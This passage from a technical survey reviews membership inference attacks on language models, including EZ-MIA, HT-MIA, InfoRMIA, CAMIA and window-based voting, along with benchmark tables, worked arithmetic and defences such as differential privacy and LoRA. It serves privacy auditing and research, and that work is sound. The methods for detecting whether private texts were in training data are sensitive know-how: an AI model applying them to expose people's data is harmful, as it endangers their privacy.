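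Jawad and colleagues trained all the weights of five models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for one pass over the data. They used two sets of clinical notes (Asclepius, which is synthetic, and Clinicalnotes), IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia. Half of each dataset served as members and half as non-members. The seven main baselines were the plain loss, Min-K%++, Zlib, SPV-MIA, the ratio of the target's loss to the base model's, and two methods that measure how the model's predictions change when the tester alters the text. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B, with the loss ratio as the baseline. It also includes EZ-MIA, which Jawad and colleagues tested separately.

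| Data | Loss ratio, TPR at 1% FPR | HT-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | HT-MIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius | 2.7% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Clinicalnotes | 38.8% | 42.5% | 46.9% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 68.4% | 59.8% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 63.2% |
| Wikipedia | 4.6% | 55.5% | 58.3% | 22.1% | 46.7% |

Selecting hard tokens helped enormously on Wikipedia, as it did for EZ-MIA on WikiText. The loss ratio did better than HT-MIA on film reviews, so the average isn't always a poor summary. The loss ratio also did better on the 70-billion-parameter model at an FPR of 1%, where it found 12.2% of members in Asclepius and HT-MIA found 6.6%, although HT-MIA had the higher AUC.

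EZ-MIA was ahead in most of these comparisons, but small gaps between results from different papers mean little. When Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned one model again with two other random seeds, HT-MIA's AUC fell from 0.884 to about 0.827. The AUCs of the other attacks they reran fell by similar amounts, and the ranking stayed the same.

Both methods depend on having the right base model. When Jawad and colleagues replaced HT-MIA's base model with an older one from the same family, the AUC fell only from 0.884 to 0.872, but the share of members it found at an FPR of 1% fell from 38% to 28%. With a base model that splits text into different tokens, the AUC was 0.525.

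### A membership score for every token

EZ-MIA and HT-MIA produce one membership decision per text. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, argue that each token should get its own membership score because a language model makes a separate prediction for each token.

Their method builds on an earlier attack called RMIA. For an example *x*, RMIA computes the ratio *p*(*x*|θ)/*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*|θ) is the probability of *x* under the target model θ and *p*(*x*) is its average probability under reference models. It computes the same ratio for a collection of other examples *z*. The score is the share of these examples whose ratio is smaller than that of *x* by at least a chosen factor. Because the score depends only on how many examples meet this condition, many values of *x* can tie for the highest score.

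InfoRMIA replaces the count with an average. It measures how much better *x* explains the target model than a typical *z* does:

$$s(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{p(\theta \mid z)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, *p*(θ|*x*) = *p*(*x*|θ)*p*(θ)/*p*(*x*), and likewise for *z*. Substituting both cancels *p*(θ):

$$s(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(z)}{p(z \mid \theta)\,p(x)}$$

The part that involves *x* is the same in every term, and the weights *p*(*z*) sum to one, so it can come out of the sum:

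$$s(x) = \log\frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x)} + \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{p(z \mid \theta)}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

In the token version, *x* is the correct next token and *z* ranges over the whole vocabulary, so the tester needs no separate collection of examples. Each score depends on the text before the token. The first token has no text before it, so a text of *T* tokens gets *T* − 1 scores, which the tester can average into a score for the whole text.

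Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. At one position, the reference model gives "furosemide" a probability of 0.1, "aspirin" 0.6 and "insulin" 0.3, and the target model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the correct word is "furosemide", the first term is log 2, or 0.69. The divergence is 0.05, so the score is 0.75. If the correct word is "insulin", the first term is −0.41 and the score is −0.35. The divergence is the same whichever word is correct, because it measures how much training changed the whole prediction.

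When the tester audits a single model, the second term is the same for every whole text and can't affect their order, as Tao and Shokri acknowledge. The ranking then depends only on the log-probability under the target minus the log of the average probability under the reference models. With one reference model, this is essentially the calibrated score from the first section. The divergence can affect the ranking only in the token version, where it differs from one position to the next.

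### Does scoring tokens detect more members?

*Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026), the final version of the paper, adds a comparison with LiRA. The target model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on AG News or on ai4privacy, a collection of synthetic documents full of invented personal details. All the attacks used one reference model.

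| Data | Passes | Measure | RMIA | InfoRMIA, whole text | InfoRMIA, tokens | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | AUC | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.795 |
| AG News | 1 | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.0% | 23.0% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| AG News | 4 | AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.882 |
| AG News | 4 | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.0% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% |
| ai4privacy | 1 | AUC | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.630 |
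| ai4privacy | 1 | TPR at 1% FPR | 6.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| ai4privacy | 4 | AUC | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.782 |
| ai4privacy | 4 | TPR at 1% FPR | 26.0% | 27.2% | 23.2% | 10.4% |

The token version had a lower AUC than the whole-text version in all four settings and found fewer members in three of them. It found more members on AG News after four passes, but that result is not very convincing. Every detection rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of about 500 members. If there were as many non-members, an FPR of 1% would be five false positives. The whole-text version also found fewer members after four passes than after one, despite a much higher AUC, which looks like noise.

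RMIA's zeros on AG News probably result from ties, as with HT-MIA at a small *K*. If more than 1% of non-members beat every comparison example, they tie at the maximum score, and no threshold can identify any members while keeping the FPR at 1%. LiRA was also at a disadvantage because it estimates how an example's score varies across reference models, and here there was only one.

Averaging token scores did not make InfoRMIA a better membership test, and Tao and Shokri call this use of token scores a proof of concept. The argument for scoring individual tokens is that it shows which parts of a text the model retained.

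### Private words and the text around them

A text's membership score is a poor guide to whether the private details in it leaked. The ai4privacy dataset marks the position of every name, phone number, password and other personal detail, so Tao and Shokri could score these tokens separately. About a fifth of the tokens were private, and their average score was 0.076, slightly below the average of 0.090 for the rest.

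Two of the ten texts with the highest overall scores had no private tokens: a French business plan for an online shop (0.331) and an announcement about software for a children's clinic (0.330). An auditor who ranked documents by membership score would put both near the top of a list of privacy risks, though neither could leak anything personal. The highest-scoring text, a passage about an online gamer, averaged 0.451 overall but 0.243 for its private tokens.

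A text can also have a low average score when its private tokens score high. An Italian record of autism diagnoses averaged only 0.207, lower than any of the top ten, while its private tokens averaged 0.667. The private tokens in a German list of students and their usernames averaged 0.435, but the whole list averaged 0.099, close to the average for all tokens in the dataset, so a test on the whole text would have shown nothing unusual.

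Some of this is expected, because a text has fewer private tokens than other tokens, so their average varies more by chance, and these are the most extreme cases among several hundred texts. The scores also don't show that anyone could extract the private details. If the divergence term is small, a score of 0.667 means the target gave the token about twice the probability that the reference models did. A password whose tokens each went from 1% to 2% is still very hard to guess. But the two texts without private tokens show that a high membership score needn't involve any private information.

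The pattern also depends on the data. Tao and Shokri used software to find names in AG News, which has no labelled private details. Tokens in people's names averaged 0.156, against 0.095 for ordinary words and 0.049 for dates. They take this as a sign that models memorise personal information more than other text, the opposite of what they found on ai4privacy. Learning names in news stories is very different from learning invented passwords, so neither result is strong evidence about private data in general.

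An auditor who wants to know whether a model retained a patient's phone number should therefore score the phone number. This requires knowing where the private details are, and Tao and Shokri present their tool for people who know this, such as the owners of the data. They recommend the average over the text for anyone else.

### When the lowest scores mislead

Tao and Shokri also tried averaging only the lowest token scores in each text, as Min-K% does. They report that this raises the AUC but finds fewer members at low FPRs, because it mainly identifies non-members. A few very low token scores are good evidence that a text was not in the training data, but their absence is weak evidence that it was, since many easy non-members have none either.

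A rule that ranks 20% of non-members below everything else and orders the remaining texts at random has an AUC of 0.60, but at an FPR of 1% it finds only 1.25% of members. A rule that instead ranks 20% of members above everything else and orders the rest at random has the same AUC, but finds 20.8% of members at that FPR.

The argument is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Tao and Shokri used MIMIR to test both ways of combining the scores on pretrained Pythia models. The table shows averages over MIMIR's seven kinds of text.

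| Pythia model | AUC, all tokens | AUC, lowest tokens | TPR at 1% FPR, all tokens | TPR at 1% FPR, lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.520 | 0.522 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1.4B | 0.522 | 0.527 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2.8B | 0.530 | 0.537 | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 6.9B | 0.527 | 0.535 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The differences are tiny, and at an FPR of 0.1% they go in both directions. The results for separate kinds of text are stronger evidence against using only the lowest-scoring tokens. On GitHub code, averaging all the tokens was better by both measures at every model size. On the other six kinds of text, the lowest-scoring tokens gave a slightly higher AUC on average, but both methods found just under 1% of members at an FPR of 1%, which is no better than guessing. The reversal in the table comes from combining GitHub code with the other six kinds.

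Tao and Shokri's reference model was the 160-million-parameter Pythia model after a single training step, because later versions had trained on the same members. At that stage the model gives all tokens roughly the same probability, so it can't correct for how hard each token is to predict. Subtracting its loss from the target model's changed the average AUC by at most 0.002.

In HT-MIA, concentrating on hard tokens had the opposite effect. On GPT-2 and Clinicalnotes, using every token gave an AUC of 0.685 and found 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. Using only the least likely 10% of tokens gave almost the same AUC, 0.690, but found 7.0% of members at the same FPR.

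The two results are compatible because the methods choose tokens differently. Min-K% and the lowest-score version of InfoRMIA select tokens by the same score they then average, so the average reflects the strongest evidence against membership in each text. HT-MIA selects tokens by how improbable they are, then scores them by whether fine-tuning raised their probability, so even the least probable token in a text can count in favour of membership.

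## Using the order of losses and local windows

Min-K%, EZ-MIA and HT-MIA would give a text the same score if its token losses were reordered. Two other methods also use the position of each loss. CAMIA (Context-Aware Membership Inference Attack), from Chang and colleagues, summarises the loss sequence in many ways and combines the results. It uses only the target model because it is meant for pretrained models, where good reference models are scarce. Window-Based Comparison, from Chen and colleagues, is meant for fine-tuned models and compares the target with its base model over short runs of tokens.

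### The signals in CAMIA

Chang and colleagues argue that a model relies most on memorised text when the context leaves the next token uncertain. A test should therefore take account of where a token occurs and what precedes it. CAMIA uses six kinds of signal:

- Early loss: the average loss over the first 200 or 300 tokens.
- Slope: the slope of a straight line fitted to the losses in order.
- Low-loss count: the share of tokens whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed number, the text's own average loss, or the average of the losses so far.
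- Irregularity: how unpredictable the sequence of losses is. One version, approximate entropy, checks how often two similar runs of eight losses remain similar when each gains a ninth. Another sorts the losses into a few bins and counts the distinct patterns.
- Repetition: how far the loss falls when the tester puts a copy of the text in the prompt and then scores the text again.
- Token diversity: the average loss divided by the share of tokens in the text that are distinct.

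The table shows the share of members that one version of each signal found at an FPR of 1%. The target was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. "Web" is the Pile's general web text.

| Signal | arXiv | Mathematics | GitHub | PubMed | HackerNews | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all tokens | 20.6% | 14.6% | 45.9% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
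| Early loss, first 200 tokens | 32.8% | 33.7% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Slope, first 800 tokens | 27.8% | 13.5% | 42.5% | 24.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Share of first 200 losses at or below 1 | 30.4% | 11.2% | 59.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Approximate entropy, first 800 tokens | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Repetition, first 200 tokens | 40.0% | 3.4% | 59.0% | 20.8% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
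| Loss divided by diversity, all tokens | 16.2% | 6.7% | 69.8% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 6.5% |

Using only the first 200 tokens beat the plain average on all six kinds of text. This fits the earlier finding that members and non-members have similar losses late in a text.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the low-loss count with the training text that switches from English to Bulgarian. The loss at the switch was 484.2, which pulled the average for the whole text up to 9.33. If the other tokens had an ordinary average of about 2.5, the text would be about 70 tokens long, and that one token would account for nearly three quarters of the average. In a count, it is just one token out of 70 above the threshold. (The example is extreme. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, so a loss of 484 may be a quirk of the model or the software.)

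Chang and colleagues' explanation for the slope is wrong, or at least not generally right. They expected the loss to fall faster in members because a memorised text should become more predictable as the model processes more of it. They show one member whose loss fell by 0.016 per token and one non-member whose loss fell by 0.001. But in their plot of average losses, members start lower than non-members and both groups end at about the same level, so the non-members' losses fall further.

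Glänte (2025), in *Semantically Aware Attacks on Text-based Models*, rebuilt CAMIA from its published description and measured the slopes of the loss. On GitHub code, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fell by an average of 0.0033 per token in non-members and 0.0004 in members. The loss also fell more steeply in non-members on arXiv, PubMed and HackerNews, and very slightly more steeply on web text. Members had the steeper fall only on mathematics. The slope can still separate the groups, but a tester who trusted the original explanation would mistake a steeper fall for a sign of membership.

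Repetition is supposed to work because seeing a text in the prompt lowers a model's loss less if the model has already trained on that text. It may instead work because the fall in loss nearly equals the original loss. A model can copy most of a text it has just read, so the loss on the second copy is probably low for members and non-members alike. On GitHub, PubMed and HackerNews, the results for repetition are within a percentage point of those for early loss. On the other three datasets they differ a lot, so copying can't fully explain the results.

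Dividing by token diversity is meant to correct for repetitive texts, which are easy to predict. If only half of a text's tokens are distinct, the division doubles its loss. The correction helped greatly on GitHub but hurt on arXiv and mathematics. But the divisor depends only on the text, so if a benchmark's members are less repetitive than its non-members, the division will separate them better even for a model that trained on neither.

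### Combining the signals

CAMIA has two ways to combine the signals. The first uses a set of known non-members to turn each signal into a p-value, the share of those non-members that look at least as much like members as the text does. It adds up the p-values, and a low total counts as evidence of membership. With three signals, p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 add up to 0.55, compared with 1.5 for an average non-member.

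Adding p-values gives every signal the same weight, but many of the signals are closely related. Glänte counts 72 variants, and half are versions of the average loss. Some use perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as the average loss, so including both counts the same evidence twice.

Other ways of combining p-values did better in some cases and worse in others. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, so a single tiny p-value can strongly affect the result. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of arXiv members found at an FPR of 1% from 25.9% to 32.1%, but lowered the share on GitHub from 60.2% to 33.0%. A tester without known members cannot tell which method to use.

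The second way is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal from known members and non-members. Principal component analysis first compresses the variants of each signal into one or two numbers. Chang and colleagues trained the regression on 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members, and tested it on the rest.

Someone investigating a company's secret training data rarely has a list of confirmed members from the same source. The p-value method requires less, but the tester still has to know whether high or low values of each signal indicate membership. This is easy to get wrong, as the slope shows.

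### What CAMIA detects

The table gives results for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The "text only" classifier, a check by Chang and colleagues, uses the words in each text and never queries the model.

| Text | AUC, text only | AUC, average loss | AUC, CAMIA (regression) | TPR at 1% FPR, average loss | TPR at 1% FPR, CAMIA (p-values) | TPR at 1% FPR, CAMIA (regression) |
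|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 7.0% | 19.5% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 78.7% | 69.7% | 81.0% |
| GitHub | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 19.5% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| PubMed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 15.5% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| HackerNews | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Web | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

On arXiv, CAMIA found 23.37% of members, more than three times the 6.97% found using the average loss. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 36.1% and 15.0%. Both methods were tested on the same texts, so the loss sequence clearly contains information that helps separate members from non-members and is lost in averaging.

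But members and non-members are easy to tell apart without the model. Chang and colleagues used the version of MIMIR with the overlap filter described earlier, which selects unusual non-members. On arXiv and GitHub, the text-only classifier had the same AUC as the average loss. On HackerNews and web text, where the two groups were hard to distinguish from the text alone, CAMIA did little better than guessing.

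The classifier found no arXiv members at an FPR of 1%, but this is weaker evidence in CAMIA's favour than it seems. The classifier was a Naive Bayes model, which often gives probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that many texts tie. Ties can produce a true positive rate of zero at a low FPR, as they probably did for RMIA.

The size of the loss gap is another reason for doubt. On GitHub, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had an average loss of 1.41 on members and 2.49 on non-members, a gap of 1.08 per token. In the fine-tuned Pythia model described earlier, three passes over the training texts lowered the members' loss by only 0.06 more than the non-members'. It's hard to believe that about one pass of pretraining produced a gap 17 times as large in a much smaller model. The gap was also about the same for the 12-billion-parameter model (1.01), although larger models usually memorise more.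 Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the member and non-member texts.

On web text, CAMIA did not always outperform earlier attacks, although Chang and colleagues write that it consistently does. With the smallest model, its regression found fewer members than the average loss did. With the largest, subtracting another language model's loss gave an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the better version of CAMIA.

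Glänte's reimplementation found a smaller advantage than published on arXiv with the 70-million-parameter model. Adding p-values found 15.1% of members, compared with the published 19.5%, and regression found at most 16.6%, compared with 23.4%. Both rates are still about twice the published result for the average loss. In other tests, some results were higher than published and others were lower. On a small GPT-Neo model, adding p-values found 29.7% of arXiv members, compared with 23.1% in the original. Regression mostly did worse than published, perhaps because the paper leaves out some of its settings and Glänte did not have the code.

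The benchmark contains few texts. Glänte lists 500 members and 500 non-members for arXiv, 268 of each for GitHub and 89 of each for mathematics. After the tester sets aside 30% of them, an FPR of 1% on the remaining texts allows three false positives for arXiv and none for mathematics. Averaging over ten random splits, as both studies did, adds no new texts. The small number of texts may be why the average loss found 78.7% of mathematics members with the smallest model and 17.3% with the largest, while its AUC hardly changed (0.95 and 0.92).

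### Window-Based Comparison

Chen and colleagues designed their method after studying 10 million tokens from the fine-tuned Pythia model. Large falls in loss on specialist terms obscured the small effect of membership, which was clearest in tokens whose loss rose. Excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, was above 18 for the changes in loss, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

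Chen and colleagues suggest why the loss on these tokens rose less in members. When a model raises the probability of specialist terms, it has to lower the probability of other words. Training on a text limits this drop for the words in that text. A good test should therefore pick up many small changes and limit the influence of the few very large ones.

Window-Based Comparison does this by voting:

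1. Compute the loss of every token under the base model and under the fine-tuned target model.
2. Subtract the target's loss from the base model's. The result, Δ, is positive where fine-tuning improved the prediction.
3. Slide a window of *w* tokens along the text, one token at a time, and add up the values of Δ inside it.
4. Record a vote of 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it isn't, ignoring its size.
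5. Take the share of windows that voted 1. Repeat this for ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens, and average the ten shares.

For a text of *n* tokens and a single window size, the score is

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\Delta_j > 0\right]$$

The window sizes are 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 15, 21, 29 and 40. They are closer together at the small end because small windows worked best.

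### One rare token

The table shows invented values of Δ for two texts of ten tokens. At position 7, the non-member contains a specialist term that the model learned from other texts.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Non-member | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

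The average is 0.10 for the member and 0.52 for the non-member, so a test based on the average ranks them in the wrong order. Without the specialist term, the non-member's average would be −0.09.

With windows of three tokens, each text has eight windows. Six of the member's windows have a positive sum, so its score is 0.75. In the non-member, only the three windows that contain the specialist term have a positive sum, so its score is 0.375. If the term's Δ were 60 instead of 6, the non-member's average would rise to 5.92, but its score would still be 0.375.

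Voting has a cost, because it throws away the size of each sum. Chen and colleagues compare it with averaging by using a standard formula for relative efficiency, which is how much less data a vote needs than an average to do equally well:

$$\text{efficiency} = 4 f(0)^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}(S)$$

*S* is the sum in a window and *f*(0) is the density of these sums at the centre of their distribution. For a normal distribution, the vote's efficiency relative to the average is 2/π, or 0.64, so a vote would need about 1.6 times as much data. A few extreme values raise the vote's efficiency because they greatly increase the variance but barely affect the density at the centre. Chen and colleagues estimate an efficiency of 2 to 5 for their data. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that membership shifts every window equally and that windows are independent, and neither is true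 here.

### Why the windows are short

Larger windows are more likely to contain an extreme token. If 2% of tokens are extreme and scattered at random, about 8% of four-token windows and 48% of 32-token windows contain at least one. On the synthetic educational texts, using only four-token windows gave an AUC of 0.834, and using only 32-token windows gave 0.702.

One likely reason a window beats a vote on each token separately is that fine-tuning hardly changes the loss of most tokens. In a token-by-token vote, a token whose loss moved by 0.001 counts as much as one whose loss moved by 1, whereas in a window the larger change decides the vote.

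The windows probably don't work by finding memorised passages, although Chen and colleagues also say that the method exploits clusters of memorised tokens. They compared the spacing of the extreme tokens with what random placement would produce, and the ratio was 1.05 for both members and non-members, where 1 means completely random. Shuffling the values of Δ within each text before applying the windows would test this directly. If the AUC stayed the same, the order of the tokens would contain no useful evidence, and the whole benefit would come from the voting.

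Chen and colleagues' results for other ways of summarising the windows support this. Across their datasets, voting had an average AUC of 0.835, the lowest window sum 0.825, the median 0.818 and the mean 0.728. Averaging the window sums is almost the same as averaging all the tokens, since every token away from the ends of the text appears in the same number of windows. The other three methods all did clearly better than the mean, so avoiding the mean seems to matter more than voting itself. The lowest sum comes from the part of the text where fine-tuning did most harm, which is where members and non-members differed most.

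Using ten window sizes added little to the AUC (0.837) but raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 12.6% to 14.6%. Overlap between windows mattered more, since this TPR fell to 7.2% without it.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Chen and colleagues compared their method with thirteen others on eleven datasets, each with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of at least 512 tokens. The thirteen did not include EZ-MIA or HT-MIA. The table gives results on the six synthetic datasets for a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The loss ratio, which was also a baseline for HT-MIA, had the best average AUC of the thirteen on these datasets.

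| Data | AUC, loss ratio | AUC, windows | TPR at 1% FPR, loss ratio | TPR at 1% FPR, windows | TPR at 0.1% FPR, loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.703 | 0.837 | 3.7% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Stanford | 0.781 | 0.854 | 8.0% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Stories | 0.769 | 0.808 | 9.1% | 16.0% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Web samples | 0.788 | 0.843 | 9.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
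| Mathematical text | 0.768 | 0.814 | 7.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| WikiHow | 0.714 | 0.802 | 4.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The average AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.826, and the average TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 6.9% to 15.8%. These results are much easier to trust than CAMIA's. A classifier that saw only the words in each text had an AUC between 0.493 and 0.502 on all six datasets, so the members and non-members were alike. Both methods in the table also use the same two models and the same losses, so the improvement must come from how they summarise those losses, as it did for EZ-MIA.

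The method needs a fairly long text. When Chen and colleagues cut the Khan Academy texts to 64 tokens, its AUC was 0.606, compared with 0.544 for the loss ratio. Its AUC rose to 0.825 at 384 tokens, but only to 0.833 at 512.

Results also varied widely between models. On the same data, the AUC was 0.961 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.942 for Llama 3.2 (3 billion), but about 0.51 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.505 for GPT-2. At an FPR of 1%, the method found 56.6% of members for GPT-J, while the loss ratio found 12.6%. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that small models memorise too little to attack does not hold in general, because EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members when the target was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The data and the training settings must matter too.

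Using the right base model as the reference is important, as it is for EZ-MIA and HT-MIA. With a smaller Pythia model (1.4 billion parameters) as the reference, the AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.774. With GPT-J it fell to 0.673, slightly below the loss ratio's 0.685. GPT-J splits text into different tokens. Chen and colleagues think this adds noise to local comparisons, and that the noise tends to average out over a whole text.

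They also tried three defences on the Khan Academy data:

| Training of the target | AUC, windows | TPR at 1% FPR, windows | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.751 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.561 | 1.9% | 4.77 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Selective paraphrasing (SOFT) | 0.494 | 1.2% | 3.48 |

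LoRA's rank sets how many extra weights the model trains, so a low rank leaves less room for memorising. A low rank protected the data nearly as well as the strictest differential privacy setting, with less harm to the model's predictions. But it gives no guarantee, whereas differential privacy with an ε of 1 limits any test to finding about 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%.

SOFT paraphrases the training texts that seem most likely to leak. It removed almost all the membership signal without raising perplexity, but part of this success comes from how membership is defined. If the model trained only on a paraphrase, the original text was never strictly a member, even though the model may have learned all of its content.

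### Voting without a reading order

Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. They don't generate text from left to right, and the loss on a token depends on which other tokens are hidden, so a text has no single loss sequence.

SAMA (Subset-Aggregated Membership Attack) adapts the voting idea to these models. The tester hides a random set of tokens and compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's on small random groups of them. Each group counts as one vote, decided by which model has the lower loss. The tester repeats this, hiding more of the text each time, and gives more weight to votes from rounds with few hidden tokens, where the predictions are less noisy. The random groups replace windows, so the method doesn't need a left-to-right order.

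## Modelling the correlations between token losses

EZ-MIA, HT-MIA and Window-Based Comparison each compare the target model with one base model. Rossi and colleagues assume a tester with more resources, who can train dozens of reference models and include the text in the training data of about half of them. This tester can also measure how much each token's loss varies between models and which tokens' losses tend to rise and fall together.

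### From one score to a list

The single-score version of LiRA averages a text's token scores and fits the "in" and "out" distributions to those averages. Rossi and colleagues keep the whole list of scores. Each model gives a text of *T* tokens a list **s** of *T* scores, which are the token losses rescaled to look more normal. The tester fits one multivariate normal distribution to the "in" lists and another to the "out" lists, and takes the ratio as before:

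$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s} \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{in}}, \Sigma_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s} \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{out}}, \Sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Each **μ** contains one mean per token. Each Σ is a *T* × *T* covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains the variance of each token's score, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how strongly the scores at positions *i* and *j* vary together.

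These correlations are across models, for one fixed text. Suppose the text is about someone's greyhound. Some reference models will happen to have trained on more conversations about dogs, and will predict both "greyhound" and "leash" slightly better whether or not they trained on this text. Differences in difficulty between texts, a major problem for simpler tests, matter much less here because each text has its own mean losses.

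### Two correlated tokens

A two-token text shows what a tester can gain from correlation. Suppose each token's score has a variance of 1 across models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, and a higher score is evidence of membership. Suppose also that training on the text raises token 1's score by 1 and doesn't affect token 2's.

If the tester adds the two scores, membership raises the sum by 1. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so its standard deviation is 1.90, and members and non-members are 0.53 standard deviations apart. Token 1 alone separates them by 1.0 standard deviation, because token 2 adds only noise to the sum.

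The best test subtracts 0.8 times the score of token 2 from the score of token 1. Membership does not affect token 2's score, but the two scores share most of their noise, so the subtraction removes much of it. The variance drops to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and the separation rises to 1/0.6, or 1.67. In the greyhound text, a good score on "greyhound" could mean that the model trained on the text or just that it predicts text about dogs well. If its score on "leash" is ordinary, the second explanation is less likely.

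In general, if **δ** is the list of shifts caused by training, the best weights and the separation they achieve are

$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}$$

The table compares these weights with a plain sum and with weights based on each token's shift and variance but not on correlation. The values are separations in standard deviations.

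| Shift in token 1, token 2 | Plain sum | Weights ignoring correlation | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 1, 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At an FPR of 0.01%, the separations in the top row correspond to finding 0.07%, 0.3% and 2.0% of members. In the bottom row, the best weights give no improvement because training shifts both tokens the same way the shared noise does. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) works through a similar two-variable case and gives the general condition. For variables with equal variance, ignoring correlation reduces the separation unless **δ** is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, meaning that multiplying **δ** by the matrix changes its length but not its direction. Real text is unlikely to meet this condition, since most tokens carry hardly any trace of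 training.

Getting the correlation wrong can be worse than ignoring it. If the tester assumes a correlation of 0.8 in the top row but the tokens are really independent, subtracting token 2 adds noise, and the separation falls from 1.0 to 0.78.

In the single-score test, a tester who fits a normal curve to the total loss measures the variance of the total directly, so the curve already includes the correlation between token losses. In the example, this variance is 3.6, whereas independent tokens would give 2. Rossi and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the test as treating token losses as independent. However, the total does not give the token losses the right weights.

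### Too many numbers to estimate

The texts in the experiments were 128 tokens long. A covariance matrix for 128 tokens has 128 variances and 8,128 covariances, so the tester must estimate 8,256 numbers per matrix for each text. Rossi and colleagues trained 64 models for each main language experiment and treated each in turn as the target, with the other 63 as reference models. Those 63 models give only 8,064 scores per text, fewer than the unknowns in one matrix, and the ratio above requires two matrices.

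The ordinary estimate fails here because the formula requires the inverse of the matrix, which doesn't exist when there are fewer models than tokens. After the tester subtracts the two group means, the losses from 63 models can vary in at most 61 of 128 independent directions, where a direction is a weighted sum of the token losses. In the other 67 directions, the estimated variance is zero, as if those sums were perfectly reliable evidence.

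Many of the estimated correlations will also arise by chance. With about 32 models trained on any given text, around 5% of unrelated token pairs will show a correlation above 0.35 or below -0.35. That is about 400 pairs in a text of 128 tokens.

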